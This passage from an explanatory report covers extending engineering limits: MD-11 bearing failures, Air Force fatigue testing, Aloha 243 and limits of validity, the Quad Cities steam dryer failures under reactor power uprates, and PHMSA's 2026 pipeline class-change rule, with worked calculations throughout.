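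The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause of the crash. LEX 18's *Louisville marks one year since deadly UPS flight crash that killed 15* reported that the investigation was still under way on the first anniversary. The chair of the NTSB (2026) said at the close of the hearing that she hoped to publish the final report by May 2027.

UPS has retired its MD-11s, but FedEx resumed flying its own in May 2026. FedEx executives said the company had done some inspection of the pylons every two years since 2008 and replaced bearings that showed early wear, according to FreightWaves' *FedEx’s MD-11 comeback to start with short cargo flight to Miami*. This may have caught some failures in time, although a FedEx aircraft also had a broken bearing race in 2022.

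Under the FAA-approved plan, operators fit the redesigned bearing, which lacks the groove where the old ones broke. They also inspect the mount more often and replace the bearing every 4,000 cycles, about two-thirds of the age at which the lug cracked in 2007. Replacing the bearing at a fixed age means that safety no longer depends on a mechanic noticing a displaced ring deep inside the pylon.

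## Testing again, on the ground and in service

Boeing postponed the MD-11 lug inspection based on a calculation, although bearings had already failed in service. Engineers who doubt a calculation can instead load a spare component on the ground until it cracks, or raise the load on the one in service in steps and watch how it responds. The U.S. Air Force uses ground tests to decide how long old aircraft may fly. Owners of nuclear reactors raise power in steps because they have no spare plant to test to failure.

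### Deciding whether an airframe needs another test

Every type of Air Force aircraft has a certified service life. To extend it, engineers must at least redo the fatigue and crack-growth analysis for the longer life and assess corrosion. They must then decide whether to check the analysis with a full-scale fatigue test, in which a rig applies the loads of flight to a complete airframe. According to *Aircraft Structure Service Life Extension Program (SLEP) Planning, Development, and Implementation* (2016), a bulletin from the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, such a test can cost $50 million or more and add five to seven years or more to the schedule. Unexpected failures during the test add to both the cost and the delay. Skipping the test saves money, but a weak spot may then first show up in an aircraft with a crew on board.

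The cost per aircraft depends on the size of the fleet. Spread over 200 aircraft, $50 million comes to $250,000 each, which is little compared with the price of a replacement. For a fleet of ten, it comes to $5 million each, and retiring the aircraft may be cheaper.

AFLCMC lists questions for the engineers to answer first. Some are about the new use, such as whether it brings new missions, heavier weights or a more severe load spectrum. Others are about the quality of the existing evidence, including how much of the fleet's flying the recorders captured, whether the damage found in service matches the predictions, and whether large cracks appeared late in the previous test without prompting a change. A crack that appeared near the end of a two-lifetime test did not matter much when the aircraft was due to retire after one lifetime, but it does if the owner wants to keep flying it. The bulletin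 has no scoring system that turns the answers into a decision, so the engineers still have to persuade whoever holds the budget.

A hypothetical example shows how an old test can stop being enough. Engineers approved an aircraft type for 10,000 flight hours after a test airframe survived 20,000 simulated hours, a factor of 2. The owner now wants to extend the limit to 15,000 hours. One aircraft has flown 8,000 hours in its original role and will fly the other 7,000 in a new role that causes fatigue damage 1.5 times as fast. Those 7,000 hours count as 10,500, which brings the total to the equivalent of 18,500 hours in the original role. Keeping the factor of 2 therefore requires a test of 37,000 simulated hours, 85% more than the original test, although the approved flight hours would rise by 50%.

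A six-year test that began with the new role would also outlast the aircraft's certified life. This aircraft has 2,000 hours of that life left, which the new role would use up in 1,333 flight hours, or about three years and four months at 400 flight hours a year. An owner who waits for the change of role before planning the test will probably have to ground aircraft or fly them less.

### From load cycling to teardown

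Engineers begin by updating the load spectrum, including any planned missions. They choose an airframe, fit it with strain gauges and build a rig that applies the loads of thousands of simulated flights. Inspectors stop the rig periodically to look for cracks and, where they can, measure how fast the cracks grow. They try to repair damage the way mechanics would in the fleet, so the test covers the repairs as well.

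After the cycling, engineers apply a single heavy load to the worn structure in a residual strength test, because an airframe can survive the cycling intact and still be too weak for a severe gust. Technicians then take the airframe apart in a teardown. They look at all of the structure and use methods such as eddy current testing on the parts whose failure could bring down the aircraft. The teardown can reveal cracks that were inaccessible while the airframe was whole.

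Engineers also use each crack's final size and growth rate to estimate how large a flaw the part must have had when the test began. This gives them a starting crack length based on real structure for their crack-growth calculations.

The test may lead to new parts, which may also need testing. A stiffer panel can shift load from one joint to another, so AFLCMC allows for further ground and flight tests of the modified design. The owner modifies the fleet and obtains a new certificate for the longer life only after any such tests.

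Even a good full-scale test usually covers only one airframe, so engineers need a margin for the differences between aircraft. It also compresses decades of flying into a few years, which leaves little time for corrosion to develop. For that reason AFLCMC treats an increase in service years separately from an increase in flight hours. Engineers may also tear down some of the oldest aircraft in the fleet, because an aircraft that has spent thirty years beside the sea can have corrosion that a test in a dry building would not produce.

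### Why composites are harder

Composites are layers of strong fibres, often carbon, in a plastic resin. They generally resist fatigue very well if they are strong enough for the heaviest loads. But much of what engineers know about extending the life of metal aircraft does not apply to composites.

A dropped tool can separate the layers inside a panel and leave almost no mark on the surface. Under the Air Force's design guidance, damage counts as visible only if a person can see it from about 1.5 metres away, as with a dent 2.5 mm deep. Less visible damage must not get worse in service, because mechanics are likely to miss it.

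An occasional heavy load can slow a crack in metal, so testers often leave out the heaviest loads to avoid making the result look too good. In a composite, those loads may do much of the damage, so leaving them out makes the test too mild. An aircraft with both materials may therefore need separate tests for its metal and composite parts. The composite specimens may also have to absorb moisture before the test, since damp resin can be weaker.

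The biggest difficulty is converting hours of one kind of use into equivalent hours of another. For a metal wing, engineers can do this by calculating a damage rate factor. According to AFLCMC, no one had validated such methods for composites by 2016. For composites, engineers have to rely on tests lasting two lifetimes, and when the use changes they must decide which of the original tests to repeat, from small samples up to whole components.

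### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

An accident in Hawaii led civil aviation to set a formal limit on test evidence. On 28 April 1988, a large section of the cabin roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 between Hilo and Honolulu, and a flight attendant died. The aircraft had made 89,680 flights in about 35,500 flight hours, an average of 24 minutes per flight, and many were short hops between islands. Cabin pressure stretches the fuselage once per flight, however short the flight is. On 90-minute routes, the aircraft would have made only about 24,000 flights in the same number of hours.

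The 737 was one of eleven older models that already had compulsory extra inspections for fatigue. The FAA's *Establishing and Implementing Limit of Validity to Prevent Widespread Fatigue Damage* (2011) explains why these inspections missed the danger. Engineers had expected that if cracks in the fuselage skin joined up, the tear would turn aside when it reached the reinforced structure around it. The skin would then fold back like a flap and let the air out safely. Someone would see the hole, or the crew would notice that the cabin no longer held pressure. A special search for small cracks at many rivets therefore seemed unnecessary.

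On the Aloha aircraft, small cracks formed at many places along one joint. They grew undetected, then joined so quickly that a large section of the fuselage failed. Engineers had counted on the fuselage tearing safely, but that required sound metal around a local crack, and in an aircraft this old the surrounding metal had cracked too. Boeing made a similar mistake about the MD-11 when it treated the second lug as a backup for the first.

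The FAA set up a task force with manufacturers and airlines, and Congress passed a law on ageing aircraft in 1991. The FAA's *Aging Airplane Program* (2010) introduced the requirement for a limit of validity only in November 2010, more than 22 years after the accident.

### Setting and extending the limit of validity

A manufacturer starts with a candidate limit based on the fleet's age, earlier tests and sometimes economics. Its engineers then list the structure most at risk, such as long rows of rivets that all carry similar stress. Unless existing evidence rules out widespread fatigue damage before the limit, they estimate when half the fleet would develop it without intervention. They then work back from that point to determine when inspections must begin and when mechanics must modify or replace the part.

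The limit is therefore partly a choice. A manufacturer might set it at 60,000 flights with no modifications, or at 80,000 if mechanics replace certain joints by 50,000. Either limit can be valid if the evidence supports it.

The FAA estimated that the rule would cost $3.6 million and bring $4.8 million in benefits, not counting any accidents it might prevent. It expected only one aircraft to retire because of the limit over 20 years, which suggests that most would retire for other reasons long before reaching it. The FAA had cut the cost by dropping a proposal to check most repairs and modifications for widespread fatigue damage. Other rules require damage tolerance inspections for these, but an operator can't assume that the limit accounts for every repair or modification a previous owner made.

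Anyone may apply to extend the limit, and an extension can cover only some of the aircraft. The FAA treats an extension as a major design change and advises applicants to allow about four years for the full-scale testing it is likely to need. Suppose the limit is 60,000 flights and the oldest aircraft has made 54,000. At 1,500 flights a year, it will reach the limit in four years, so work on the extension should already have begun. If 120,000 simulated flights supported the old limit, a limit of 80,000 would need 160,000 to keep the same two-to-one ratio.

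The limit is set in flights or hours, so, like a logbook, it does not reflect how hard an operator flies. The supporting data must therefore include the loads that the engineers assumed.

### Three ways to raise a reactor's power

Owners of nuclear plants have increased the power of their reactors since the 1970s. They call the change a power uprate, and the NRC recognises three types:

| Type of uprate | Largest increase | How the owner achieves it |
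|---|---|---|
| Measurement uncertainty recapture | 2% | Measures the flow of water into the reactor more accurately |
| Stretch | 7% | Changes instrument settings and uses spare capacity in the original design |
| Extended | 20% | Replaces or modifies major equipment, such as turbines and pumps |

A measurement uncertainty recapture works because safety analyses allow for errors in measuring power. If the old instruments could be wrong by 2%, the analysis has to cover 102% of licensed power. With new instruments that are accurate to within 0.5%, the owner can raise power by about 1.5% and stay within the same analysis. This is a proper use of margin because the owner can identify the uncertainty that the new instruments removed.

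An extended uprate is much larger, and it sends considerably more steam through pipes, valves and other parts that the owner may not have replaced.

### The failures at Quad Cities

Quad Cities, a plant in Illinois with two boiling water reactors, was one of the first to try an extended uprate. In late 2001, the NRC approved power increases of about 17% there and at Dresden, also owned by Exelon. The trouble began in the steam dryers, large metal assemblies at the top of each reactor vessel that remove water droplets from the steam on its way to the turbine.

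The dates and running times below come from the NRC's training manual.

| Date | Reactor | Days at higher power | What inspectors found in the dryer |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2002 | Quad Cities 2 | 90 | A broken cover plate, with pieces in the steam line |
| June 2003 | Quad Cities 2 | 300 | A failed outer hood, with broken braces and tie bars |
| October 2003 | Dresden 2 | 700 | Cracks 10 cm long |
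| November 2003 | Quad Cities 1 | 330 | A failed hood, with a piece 15 by 23 cm missing |
| December 2003 | Dresden 3 | 300 | Two 10 cm cracks right through the metal |
| March 2004 | Quad Cities 2 | 240 | Many cracks, some beside the repairs made in 2003 |

The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 512th Meeting* (2004), a transcript from two months after the last of these discoveries, records how engineers explained each one at the time. They attributed the first failure to an unlucky match between the vibration in the steam and the natural frequency of one plate. They replaced the plate, about 6 mm thick, with one twice as thick to change its frequency. No other part nearby had the same frequency, so the NRC considered the problem solved.

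A year later the hood of the same dryer had a crack 2.3 metres long. This time engineers partly blamed a relief valve that had opened by itself and failed to close. A committee member wondered whether vibration had instead opened the valve. The repair was again to strengthen the metal.

After the third dryer failure at the plant, this time in the other reactor, workers searched for the missing piece with a robotic camera and concluded from marks on a pump that it had fallen to the bottom of the reactor vessel. They also found that vibration had wrecked the mechanism of a relief valve on the main steam line, so the valve no longer worked. Unlike the dryer, the relief valve has a safety function. After the March 2004 inspection, Exelon agreed not to run Quad Cities above its original power again without the NRC's approval.

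Each return to higher power was in effect another test, but a poorly designed one. The main warning was wetter steam, which appeared only after something had broken. NRC staff could not point to a set of vibration readings taken at the original full power for comparison. Each repair strengthened the part that had failed last, so the next run mostly showed which part was now the weakest.

### A tone in the valve pipes

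The worst loads on the dryer came from sound, though some extra load was predictable from the increased flow. The force of turbulent flow rises with the square of its speed, so 17% more flow brings about 37% more force.

Relief and safety valves sit on short pipes that branch off the main steam lines. In Nuclear Engineering International's *When is a BWR like a Coke bottle?* (2010), John Hosler of EPRI compares steam passing these pipes to someone blowing across a bottle. The steam sheds small vortices at the edge of the opening. At most steam speeds this has little effect, but if the vortices form at the short pipe's natural frequency, the sound builds up, travels back along the steam line to the reactor vessel and shakes the steam dryer.

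Two simple formulas give the frequencies:

pipe's tone = c ÷ (4 × L)

vortex frequency = St × U ÷ d

Here c is the speed of sound in the steam, L is the length of the branch pipe, U is the speed of the steam and d is the width of the opening. St depends on the shape of the opening and is often around 0.4. In a hypothetical plant, sound travels through the steam at 480 metres per second and the branch pipe is 0.8 metres long, so the pipe's tone is 150 cycles per second. The opening is 0.16 metres wide.

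| Steam flow | Steam speed (m/s) | Vortices per second | Pipe's tone (cycles per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 125 | 150 |
| 10% more | 55 | 137.5 | 150 |
| 20% more | 60 | 150 | 150 |

The pipe vibrates little at the original flow and may vibrate only slightly more with 10% more flow. With 20% more, the frequencies match and the vibration is much stronger. An engineer who extrapolated in a straight line from the first two measurements would badly underestimate the third.

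The frequency also explains how a plate could break within three months. At 150 cycles per second, a part goes through about 13 million cycles a day and nearly 1.2 billion in 90 days. The Aloha 737 had been through fewer than 90,000 pressure cycles in 19 years.

### Why the review looked elsewhere

The advisory committee had considered the higher flow before it supported the uprates, but its member John Sieber told the NRC meeting that it had worried mostly about corrosion inside the pipes. Corrosion was a real and familiar problem, and it tends to develop slowly enough for inspectors to follow. Another member, William Shack, called the dryer failures an engineering failure because vibration was also a familiar problem, and reviewers had heard that it had been analysed and was acceptable.

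The analysis was too simple to reveal a resonance because it treated the load on the dryer largely as a steady pressure difference. General Electric, the reactors' designer, was still developing a method for analyzing loads that change rapidly.

The dryer was classified as having no safety function, so its makers did not have to build it to the nuclear construction code, and no rule required plant owners to inspect it. Some owners inspected it carefully during refuelling and others hardly at all, so no one could be sure which cracks at Dresden were older than the uprate. NRC staff had also assumed that a cracked dryer was unlikely to shed pieces. Once one did, the classification was a poor guide to the risk, because loose metal could reach valves that the plant needs in an accident.

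### Finding the source and damping it

Exelon replaced the dryers in both reactors and put instruments on the new one in Quad Cities 2, so its engineers could measure the loads on the dryer and compare them with readings from the steam lines. The engineers reported in *Quad Cities Unit 2 Main Steam Line Acoustic Source Identification* that the relief and safety valve pipes were the main source of the large pressure waves.

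Even with a stronger dryer, the sound could still have damaged valves and pipe supports. The engineers therefore used small-scale models to develop acoustic side branches, which are extra pieces of pipe attached to the valve pipes. These change the frequency of the valve pipe's tone and contain material that absorbs sound. In later tests at the plant, vibration at the full uprated power was lower than it had been at the original power.

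Exelon could obtain this impressive result only because the engineers had measured the cause. The two years spent fitting stronger plates and braces had produced much less information and involved several shutdowns.

### Raising power against a strain limit

Most owners prefer not to install many sensors in a dryer. EPRI's *BWRVIP-194NP* (2008) describes a method that instead uses strain gauges on the outside of the main steam pipes. Pressure waves in the steam stretch the pipes very slightly, and a computer model uses the readings to calculate how hard the waves push on the dryer. A second model calculates the stress in the metal. Continuum Dynamics, which developed the method, checked the first model against the instrumented dryer at Quad Cities, partly with a blind test, and the second against measurements from a full-size dryer on a shaking machine.

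An owner can use the method before asking to run at higher power. Engineers take readings at the current power, use scale models to estimate how the waves will grow with faster flow, and calculate the stress on the dryer. They also draw limit curves, which set the largest strain they will accept in the steam pipes at each frequency.

Suppose that at the current power, the highest stress in a dryer is 40% of what the metal can safely bear. The pressure waves could then grow to 2.5 times their present size before the stress reached the limit. Turbulence alone would raise them to about 1.2 times their present size with 10% more flow and 1.4 times with 20% more, so the uprate looks safe if nothing else makes the waves grow. But if the waves at 150 cycles per second have tripled when flow is up 15%, the engineers must reduce power, even if the licence allows them to continue.

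A strain limit gives a warning before anything breaks. Waiting at each step to see whether cracks appear would be much less useful, because the first dryer at Quad Cities ran for 90 days before anyone discovered its failure, and no owner would hold power steady for that long after every small increase. The NRC manual, which lists more than 60 uprate-related events since 1997, also recommends raising power in small, closely monitored steps.

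The method's full-scale measurements of pressure on a dryer came from only one reactor. For a dryer or steam line of a very different shape, the method would rely more on the scale models.

### An experiment, according to its critics

In *Snap, Crackle, & Pop* (2004), the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an American advocacy group, wrote that extended power uprates should be called "experimental" power uprates. It pointed out that, by their own account, neither Exelon nor the NRC knew enough to stop the damage. UCS then asked why this ignorance should affect only equipment that vibration breaks in normal operation. Emergency pumps and valves mostly stand idle, so if the higher power has made them inadequate, the owner may find out only during an accident.

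The advisory committee's chairman, Mario Bonaca, shared this worry. Sieber thought the danger was smaller in one respect, because these uprates kept reactor pressure the same, so steam would rush out of a broken pipe with about the same force as before. But he agreed that faster flow would put more force on some valves as they closed.

The industry replies that Quad Cities was exceptional. Hosler told Nuclear Engineering International in 2010 that no other plant had experienced anything comparable and that serious fatigue cracking in dryers was rare. Vermont Yankee and Hope Creek had carried out uprates with their existing dryers. Owners could use the dimensions of the valve pipes to predict whether a resonance was likely, and the NRC now required detailed analysis and testing of the dryer for any uprate above 2%.

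This answer is convincing for dryers, but it does not cover standby equipment. Raising power in steps does not cover it either, because that tests only the parts that run in normal operation. Emergency equipment needs its own analysis and tests under accident conditions. As for the word "experimental", a proper experiment would have included sensors, a baseline and a rule for when to stop, all of which would have helped at Quad Cities.

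### The present wave of uprates

US plants are now preparing many more uprates. According to the NRC's *Powering Up*, the agency has approved 172 uprates since 1977, adding about 8 gigawatts of electricity, and expects applications for another 30 reactors by 2030. The NRC's March 2026 list, *Expected Applications for Power Uprates*, has 32 entries through 2032, worth about 2.4 gigawatts. Twenty are extended uprates.

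Much of the demand comes from data centres. In October 2026 Google agreed to buy 890 megawatts from uprates at 11 reactors over 20 years, according to Reuters' *Google signs massive 3.6-GW power deal with Constellation Energy in US*. Constellation, which now runs Quad Cities, expects the first of this power in 2028. The federal government has also conditionally offered to lend the company up to $5 billion for uprates, according to the Institute for Energy Research's *Trump Department of Energy Offers Constellation Energy $5 Billion of Financing*.

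The NRC has shortened its review targets at the same time. NEI (2025), the Nuclear Energy Institute, gives the old and new figures:

| Type of uprate | Old target | New target |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement uncertainty recapture | 9 months | 6 months |
| Stretch | 12 months | 9 months |
| Extended | 18 months | 12 months |

The NRC announced the new targets in a letter of May 2024, according to its *Power Uprate Review Readiness*. It had the same 12-month target for extended uprates more than a decade earlier, and missed it by 16 months at Nine Mile Point 2 in New York, mainly because the owner took a long time to send a revised analysis of the steam dryer (NRC, 2012). Such a target puts pressure on reviewers, but accepting the original analysis to save time would have been unwise after Quad Cities.

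The NRC plans to save effort by sorting the parts of each application into those that need minimal, limited or comprehensive review. It has approved so many uprates that it should not have to study every routine question again. The risk is that it will give something important too little review, since in 2001 a steam dryer would have been an obvious candidate for minimal review. According to NEI's *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews*, NRC staff also expect that the advisory committee will not need to look at most applications, though it would still be involved in the first ones and any unusual ones. The committee did not prevent the failures at Quad Cities, but its members had asked about margins before the first uprates, and in 2004 they pressed the staff hard on why the plant kept restarting.

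A Constellation spokesman listed Quad Cities among the plants in the Google deal, according to The Vanguard USA's *Google backs 890 MW nuclear uprates, DOE offers Vistra $4.2B*. Some of the extra output may come from better turbines, which need no more steam. If the plan does involve more steam, the vortices at the valve pipes will form faster than they did when Exelon tested its side branches. The engineers will then have to take new measurements and set new limits as they raise the power.

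## Choosing between lower limits, replacement and closer monitoring

Once engineers have finished their calculations, inspections and tests, the owner has to decide whether to keep the component's existing limits, lower them, repair or replace the part, monitor it more closely or retire it. Two owners of the same component may reasonably choose differently. After the Louisville crash, UPS retired its MD-11s, while FedEx returned to flying them with redesigned bearings and more frequent inspections.

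### Acting on a calculated risk

The U.S. Air Force bases this choice on the chance of catastrophic structural failure per flight. A chance of 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) or less is adequate for long-term operation, and a chance above 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) is unacceptable. Between these limits, engineers consider inspection, repair, operating restrictions, modification or replacement.

Suppose engineers calculate that a weakness in a part creates a 1 in a million chance of losing the aircraft on each flight. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each make 300 flights a year would lose one about every 33 years on average. New parts would fix the weakness but take two years to arrive, and the chance of losing an aircraft in that time is about 6%. If extra inspections caught nine out of ten cracks in time, that chance would fall to about 0.6%, and the risk per flight to 1 in 10 million.

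Inspections alone bring the calculated risk within the long-term limit, but the true risk is higher if every inspection misses cracks in the same hidden spot. If the owner cancelled the new parts, the fleet would carry that higher risk for decades instead of two years. Whether replacement saves money depends on how long the aircraft will stay in service. If the extra inspections cost $40,000 a year per aircraft and the new part costs $300,000, replacement pays for itself in seven and a half years, so an aircraft due to retire in three years is cheaper to inspect.

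The Air Force expects engineers to compare the options in this way, including how each affects the number of aircraft available to fly. Engineers also have to report the updated risk for formal acceptance, so that nobody can let a fleet move into the middle band without that acceptance.

These limits apply to the chance of failure, so they help less when that chance stays the same but a failure would do more harm, such as when a developer builds houses beside a gas pipeline.

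### How new houses lower a pressure limit

US gas pipeline rules, set by the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), require a larger safety margin where more people live. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2026), a rule published that January, traces the idea to a 1955 industry standard. Operators count the occupied buildings within 220 yards (about 200 metres) of the pipe along any continuous mile. The count puts the pipe in one of four classes, each with its own limit on the stress in the steel.

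The pressure limit follows from the stress limit. Imagine cutting a length L of pipe in half lengthwise. Gas at pressure P pushes the halves apart with a force of P × D × L, where D is the diameter. The two cut edges, each of thickness t, resist that force over an area of 2 × t × L. Dividing force by area gives the stress in the wall:

stress = P × D ÷ (2 × t)

If the rules allow a fraction F of the steel's yield strength S, the stress at which it starts to deform permanently, the highest permitted pressure is:

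P = (2 × S × t ÷ D) × F

A pipe 30 inches across, with a 0.375-inch wall and steel that yields at 52,000 pounds per square inch (psi), reaches yield at an internal pressure of 2 × 52,000 × 0.375 ÷ 30 = 1,300 psi. The full formula has two more factors, for the type of seam and for high temperatures, and both are 1 in this example.

| Class | Surroundings | Permitted share of yield | Pressure limit |
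|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 10 buildings | 72% | 936 psi |
| 2 | 11 to 45 buildings | 60% | 780 psi |
| 3 | 46 or more buildings | 50% | 650 psi |
| 4 | Mostly buildings of four or more storeys | 40% | 520 psi |

A pipe also enters Class 3 if it passes within 100 yards of a building or a small outdoor area, such as a playground, that 20 or more people normally use. The pressure would have to rise 39% above the Class 1 limit before the steel yielded, compared with 100% above the Class 3 limit.

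### Three older options

When a pipe's class changes, its operator has 24 months to make the pressure limit meet the new class's requirements. PHMSA's *2026 Class Change Rule Fact Sheet* lists three established ways to do so: lower the pressure, replace the pipe or test it at a higher pressure.

Lowering the pressure from 936 to 650 psi is the simplest option and the only one of the three that also makes a rupture less harmful. PHMSA estimates the distance within which a rupture could seriously affect people as 0.69 × √(p × d²) feet, with the pressure p in psi and the diameter d in inches. For the 30-inch pipe, this distance falls from 633 feet to 528, which reduces the area at risk by 31%. However, the pipe then carries less gas, and a place with many new houses usually needs more.

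Replacing the pipe allows the pressure to stay at 936 psi, but with the same steel, the new wall would have to be 0.54 inches thick. Industry associations estimated in 2020 that operators spent $200 million to $300 million a year replacing less than 75 miles of pipe solely because of class changes, or at least $2.7 million a mile. The work also interrupts supply and releases gas.

A pressure test can justify keeping the old limit if the pipe moves up by one class. A Class 2 pipe entering Class 3 has to withstand 1.5 times its operating limit, usually for eight hours, and an earlier test can count. For a limit of 780 psi, the test pressure is 1,170 psi, or 90% of the 1,300 psi at which the steel yields. Keeping a limit of 936 psi on a Class 1 pipe entering Class 3 would require a test at 1,404 psi, which is above the yield pressure. The older rules therefore already accept a test in place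 of some safety margin, but seldom for a pipe that moves up two classes.

### The option added in 2026

The new rule lets the operator keep the old pressure in Class 3 if it inspects and monitors the pipe more closely. The stress limit stays at 72% of yield for pipe designed for Class 1 and 60% for pipe designed for Class 2. PHMSA had allowed similar arrangements through individual permits since 2004. It issued 46 permits and refused about half of the requests.

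Only transmission lines qualify, and an in-line inspection tool, a device that travels inside the pipe and measures its wall, must be able to pass through them. The rule excludes:

- bare pipe, which has no coating to protect it from corrosion;
- pipe with wrinkle bends, an old type of bend with ripples in the metal;
- pipe with lap-welded seams or other seams that the regulations rate as weaker than the pipe;
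- pipe that has leaked or ruptured in service because of cracking, or that has similar pipe within five miles that has done so.

It does not cover Class 4, where PHMSA says it lacks the experience and data. The operator's main duties are as follows.

| Deadline or frequency | Task |
|---|---|
| Within 24 months | Inspect the pipe internally and repair serious defects |
| Within 24 months | Have a pressure test to at least 1.25 times the operating limit and complete records of the steel |
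| Within 24 months | Have valves on both sides that close automatically or by remote control |
| Within 24 months | Check the depth of soil over the pipe, survey any suspect coating and notify PHMSA |
| Every month | Patrol the route |
| Four times a year | Survey for leaks |
| Every year | Check whether the class has changed again |
| At least every seven years | Repeat the internal inspection and survey the corrosion protection |

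The yearly check is the kind of recount that nobody did for the ships passing the Key Bridge. For other pipelines, the rules require a study whenever population growth indicates a new class, but they set no schedule for checking for that growth.

The 24 months run from 16 March 2026, when the rule took effect, or from the change of class, whichever is later. Operators that lowered the pressure years ago may also use the new option to raise it again. For the 30-inch pipe, returning from 650 to 936 psi would take four steps of 71.5 psi, after all the initial work. As first published, the rule seemed to require operators with old class changes to finish that work by March 2028. PHMSA's May 2026 correction, also titled *Pipeline Safety*, started the 24 months for such restorations on the day the operator decides to begin, if that is after the effective date, so an operator can still restore the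 pressure many years from now.

### What the rule would save

PHMSA estimates savings of $461 million a year. It lists savings of $593.2 million from avoided pipe replacement and $13.3 million from avoided permit applications. Subtracting the $61.5 million cost of the new inspections and other work leaves $545 million, so either one of the figures is wrong or the total includes an unlisted cost. The estimate is also well above the $200 million to $300 million that the industry said it was spending on these replacements. The savings are probably large, but the $461 million estimate is unreliable.

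*PHMSA’s Class Location Change Final Rule*, from INGAA, the trade association for interstate gas pipelines, repeats the estimate and says the savings could reach consumers. It also says the rule could prevent about 287,000 tonnes of methane emissions over 15 years because operators would empty fewer pipes.

### The case for and against

Operators argue, with good reason, that the class system is based on the number of nearby houses, not the condition of the pipe. A thick wall can corrode for years without anyone knowing, and a pressure test shows only that the pipe was strong enough on the day of the test. The NTSB found in 2015 that in-line inspections led to 663 repairs per 1,000 miles, compared with 35 for pressure tests. Many of the defects found by in-line inspection were probably too small to fail a pressure test, but an operator that knows about them can monitor or repair them before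 they grow. The industry associations said that the money spent replacing 75 miles of pipe could pay for in-line inspection of more than 25,000 miles. That would be a better use of the money, but the rule does not require operators to spend the savings that way.

The Pipeline Safety Trust, an advocacy group, was not convinced that the rule was necessary. It preferred individual permits, which let the regulator examine each pipe and let the public comment. Some state regulators said they had seen operators manage inspection programmes badly. Accufacts, a consultancy, pointed to pipelines that ruptured soon after an in-line inspection and warned against overselling the inspection tools.

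Accufacts nevertheless supported PHMSA's 2020 proposal because of its strict conditions, and the Trust called it careful. But PHMSA later relaxed some of those conditions. The proposal excluded pipe with certain older types of welded seam and pipe with cracks deeper than 20% of the wall thickness, but the final rule accepts both if the operator inspects and repairs them. Their support for the proposal is therefore weak evidence that they support the final rule.

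PHMSA's best evidence is that nobody has reported a leak or rupture on any pipe with a class-change permit. The NTSB cautioned that the sample was small and that the permits had involved unusually close scrutiny. A rough calculation supports the NTSB's concern about sample size. According to industry figures, US gas transmission lines had 1,531 reportable incidents in 15 years on about 298,000 miles of pipe, or about one a year for every 2,900 miles. If the permits had covered 100 miles for 20 years, ordinary pipe of that length would have had about an even chance of having no reportable incidents in that time.

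The evidence on older seams has a similar weakness. Since 2010, PHMSA has recorded 31 failures of the pipe or weld material on pipe with these seams, none of them in "high consequence areas", where operators already have to run inspection programmes. But these areas contain only about 7% of transmission mileage. If older seams are spread evenly and the programmes make no difference, one would expect two or three failures there, with about a 9% chance of seeing none. The record is encouraging but inconclusive evidence that the programmes work.

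### Can knowledge stand in for margin?

PHMSA says the new requirements provide a margin of safety that "meets or exceeds" the older approach. Its *2026 Class Change Rule Overview* describes the expected safety benefits more cautiously, as "consistent with" the existing rules. If margin means spare strength, the stronger claim is wrong for the 30-inch pipe, which would keep its Class 1 margin of 39% instead of the 100% that a new Class 3 pipe would have. The claim can be true only if inspection prevents enough failures to make up for the smaller strength margin.

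Suppose corrosion starts to thin a long patch of the pipe wall by 0.01 inches a year just after an inspection. At 936 psi, the steel yields when the patch has lost 28% of its thickness, after 10.5 years. At 650 psi, it yields when the patch has lost 50%, after almost 19 years. With inspections every seven years, the pipe at the higher pressure is inspected once before it yields, and the pipe at the lower pressure twice. Steel does not burst as soon as it yields, so both pipes have more time than this, but the one at the higher pressure still depends more on each inspection.

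By the first inspection, the patch has lost 19% of its thickness, which a modern tool should detect. According to PHMSA, such tools are accurate to within 10% of the wall thickness 80% of the time. A reading too low by that amount would show a loss of 9%, and the operator might decide that no repair was due. The rule reduces this danger by requiring operators to check a sample of readings against direct measurements of the pipe.

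Operators generally have to repair several kinds of defect in Class 3 pipe within a year if the predicted failure pressure is below 1.5 times the operating limit. Under the new option, the factor for Class 1 pipe is 1.39, which leaves less room for error. With an operating limit of 936 psi, the usual factor would set the repair threshold at 1,404 psi, which is more than the pipe can take without yielding, even when undamaged.

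Inspection is a poor substitute for a safety margin where the inspection tools work badly. Of ten failures at wrinkle bends between 2009 and 2024, seven came within seven years of an in-line inspection, the interval the new rule allows. A Mississippi pipeline failed at a wrinkle bend in 2011, a year after an inspection, and another bend nearby failed in 2024. Investigators concluded that inspection and the current repair rules would not have prevented the 2024 failure. PHMSA therefore kept excluding wrinkle bends, although its advisory committee had suggested doing so only where the ground might move.

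An internal inspection cannot predict that an excavator will hit the pipe next week. Excavation is a leading cause of pipeline incidents, especially near construction. Monthly patrols and markers help, but a contractor can dig and refill a trench between patrols. The thicker wall of a replacement pipe would give some protection even if nobody knew the contractor was there.

Knowing the pipe's condition also does not reduce the harm from a rupture. The new valves limit that harm by cutting off the gas sooner, but they can stay at the spacing for the original class, which is up to 20 miles for Class 1. The NTSB doubted that the proposed spacing and the 30 minutes allowed for closing the valves would be enough. People living nearby may not know that the operator has chosen this option. The advisory committee voted 10 to 3 for PHMSA to consider a way to notify them, but PHMSA declined, partly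 because operators do not normally notify residents when they follow a regulation.

Letting an operator keep a higher pressure in return for closer monitoring is therefore easiest to defend for well-documented pipe whose main threat is slow corrosion. It is hardest to defend where the main threats are excavation damage or cracks that the tools cannot size reliably. The rules also need to define clearly when the operator must give up the higher pressure. Under the 2020 proposal, the operator would have had to do so after finding a serious crack. Operators objected that one crack could undo years of successful management, while the Pipeline Safety Trust asked why a crack that kept a pipe out of the programme should not also remove it. Under the final rule, the operator loses the option only after the pipe leaks or ruptures in service, and then has up to 24 months to test it, replace it or lower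 the pressure. The strain limits for reactor steam lines are a better model, because they require engineers to reduce power before anything breaks.

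## Software under new conditions and the value of its past record

An operator can measure how much steel a pipeline has lost to corrosion, but software doesn't corrode or crack. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli explain that software faults exist from the start and that the inputs determine whether they cause a failure. The same code can therefore work for years in one use and fail within a minute in another.

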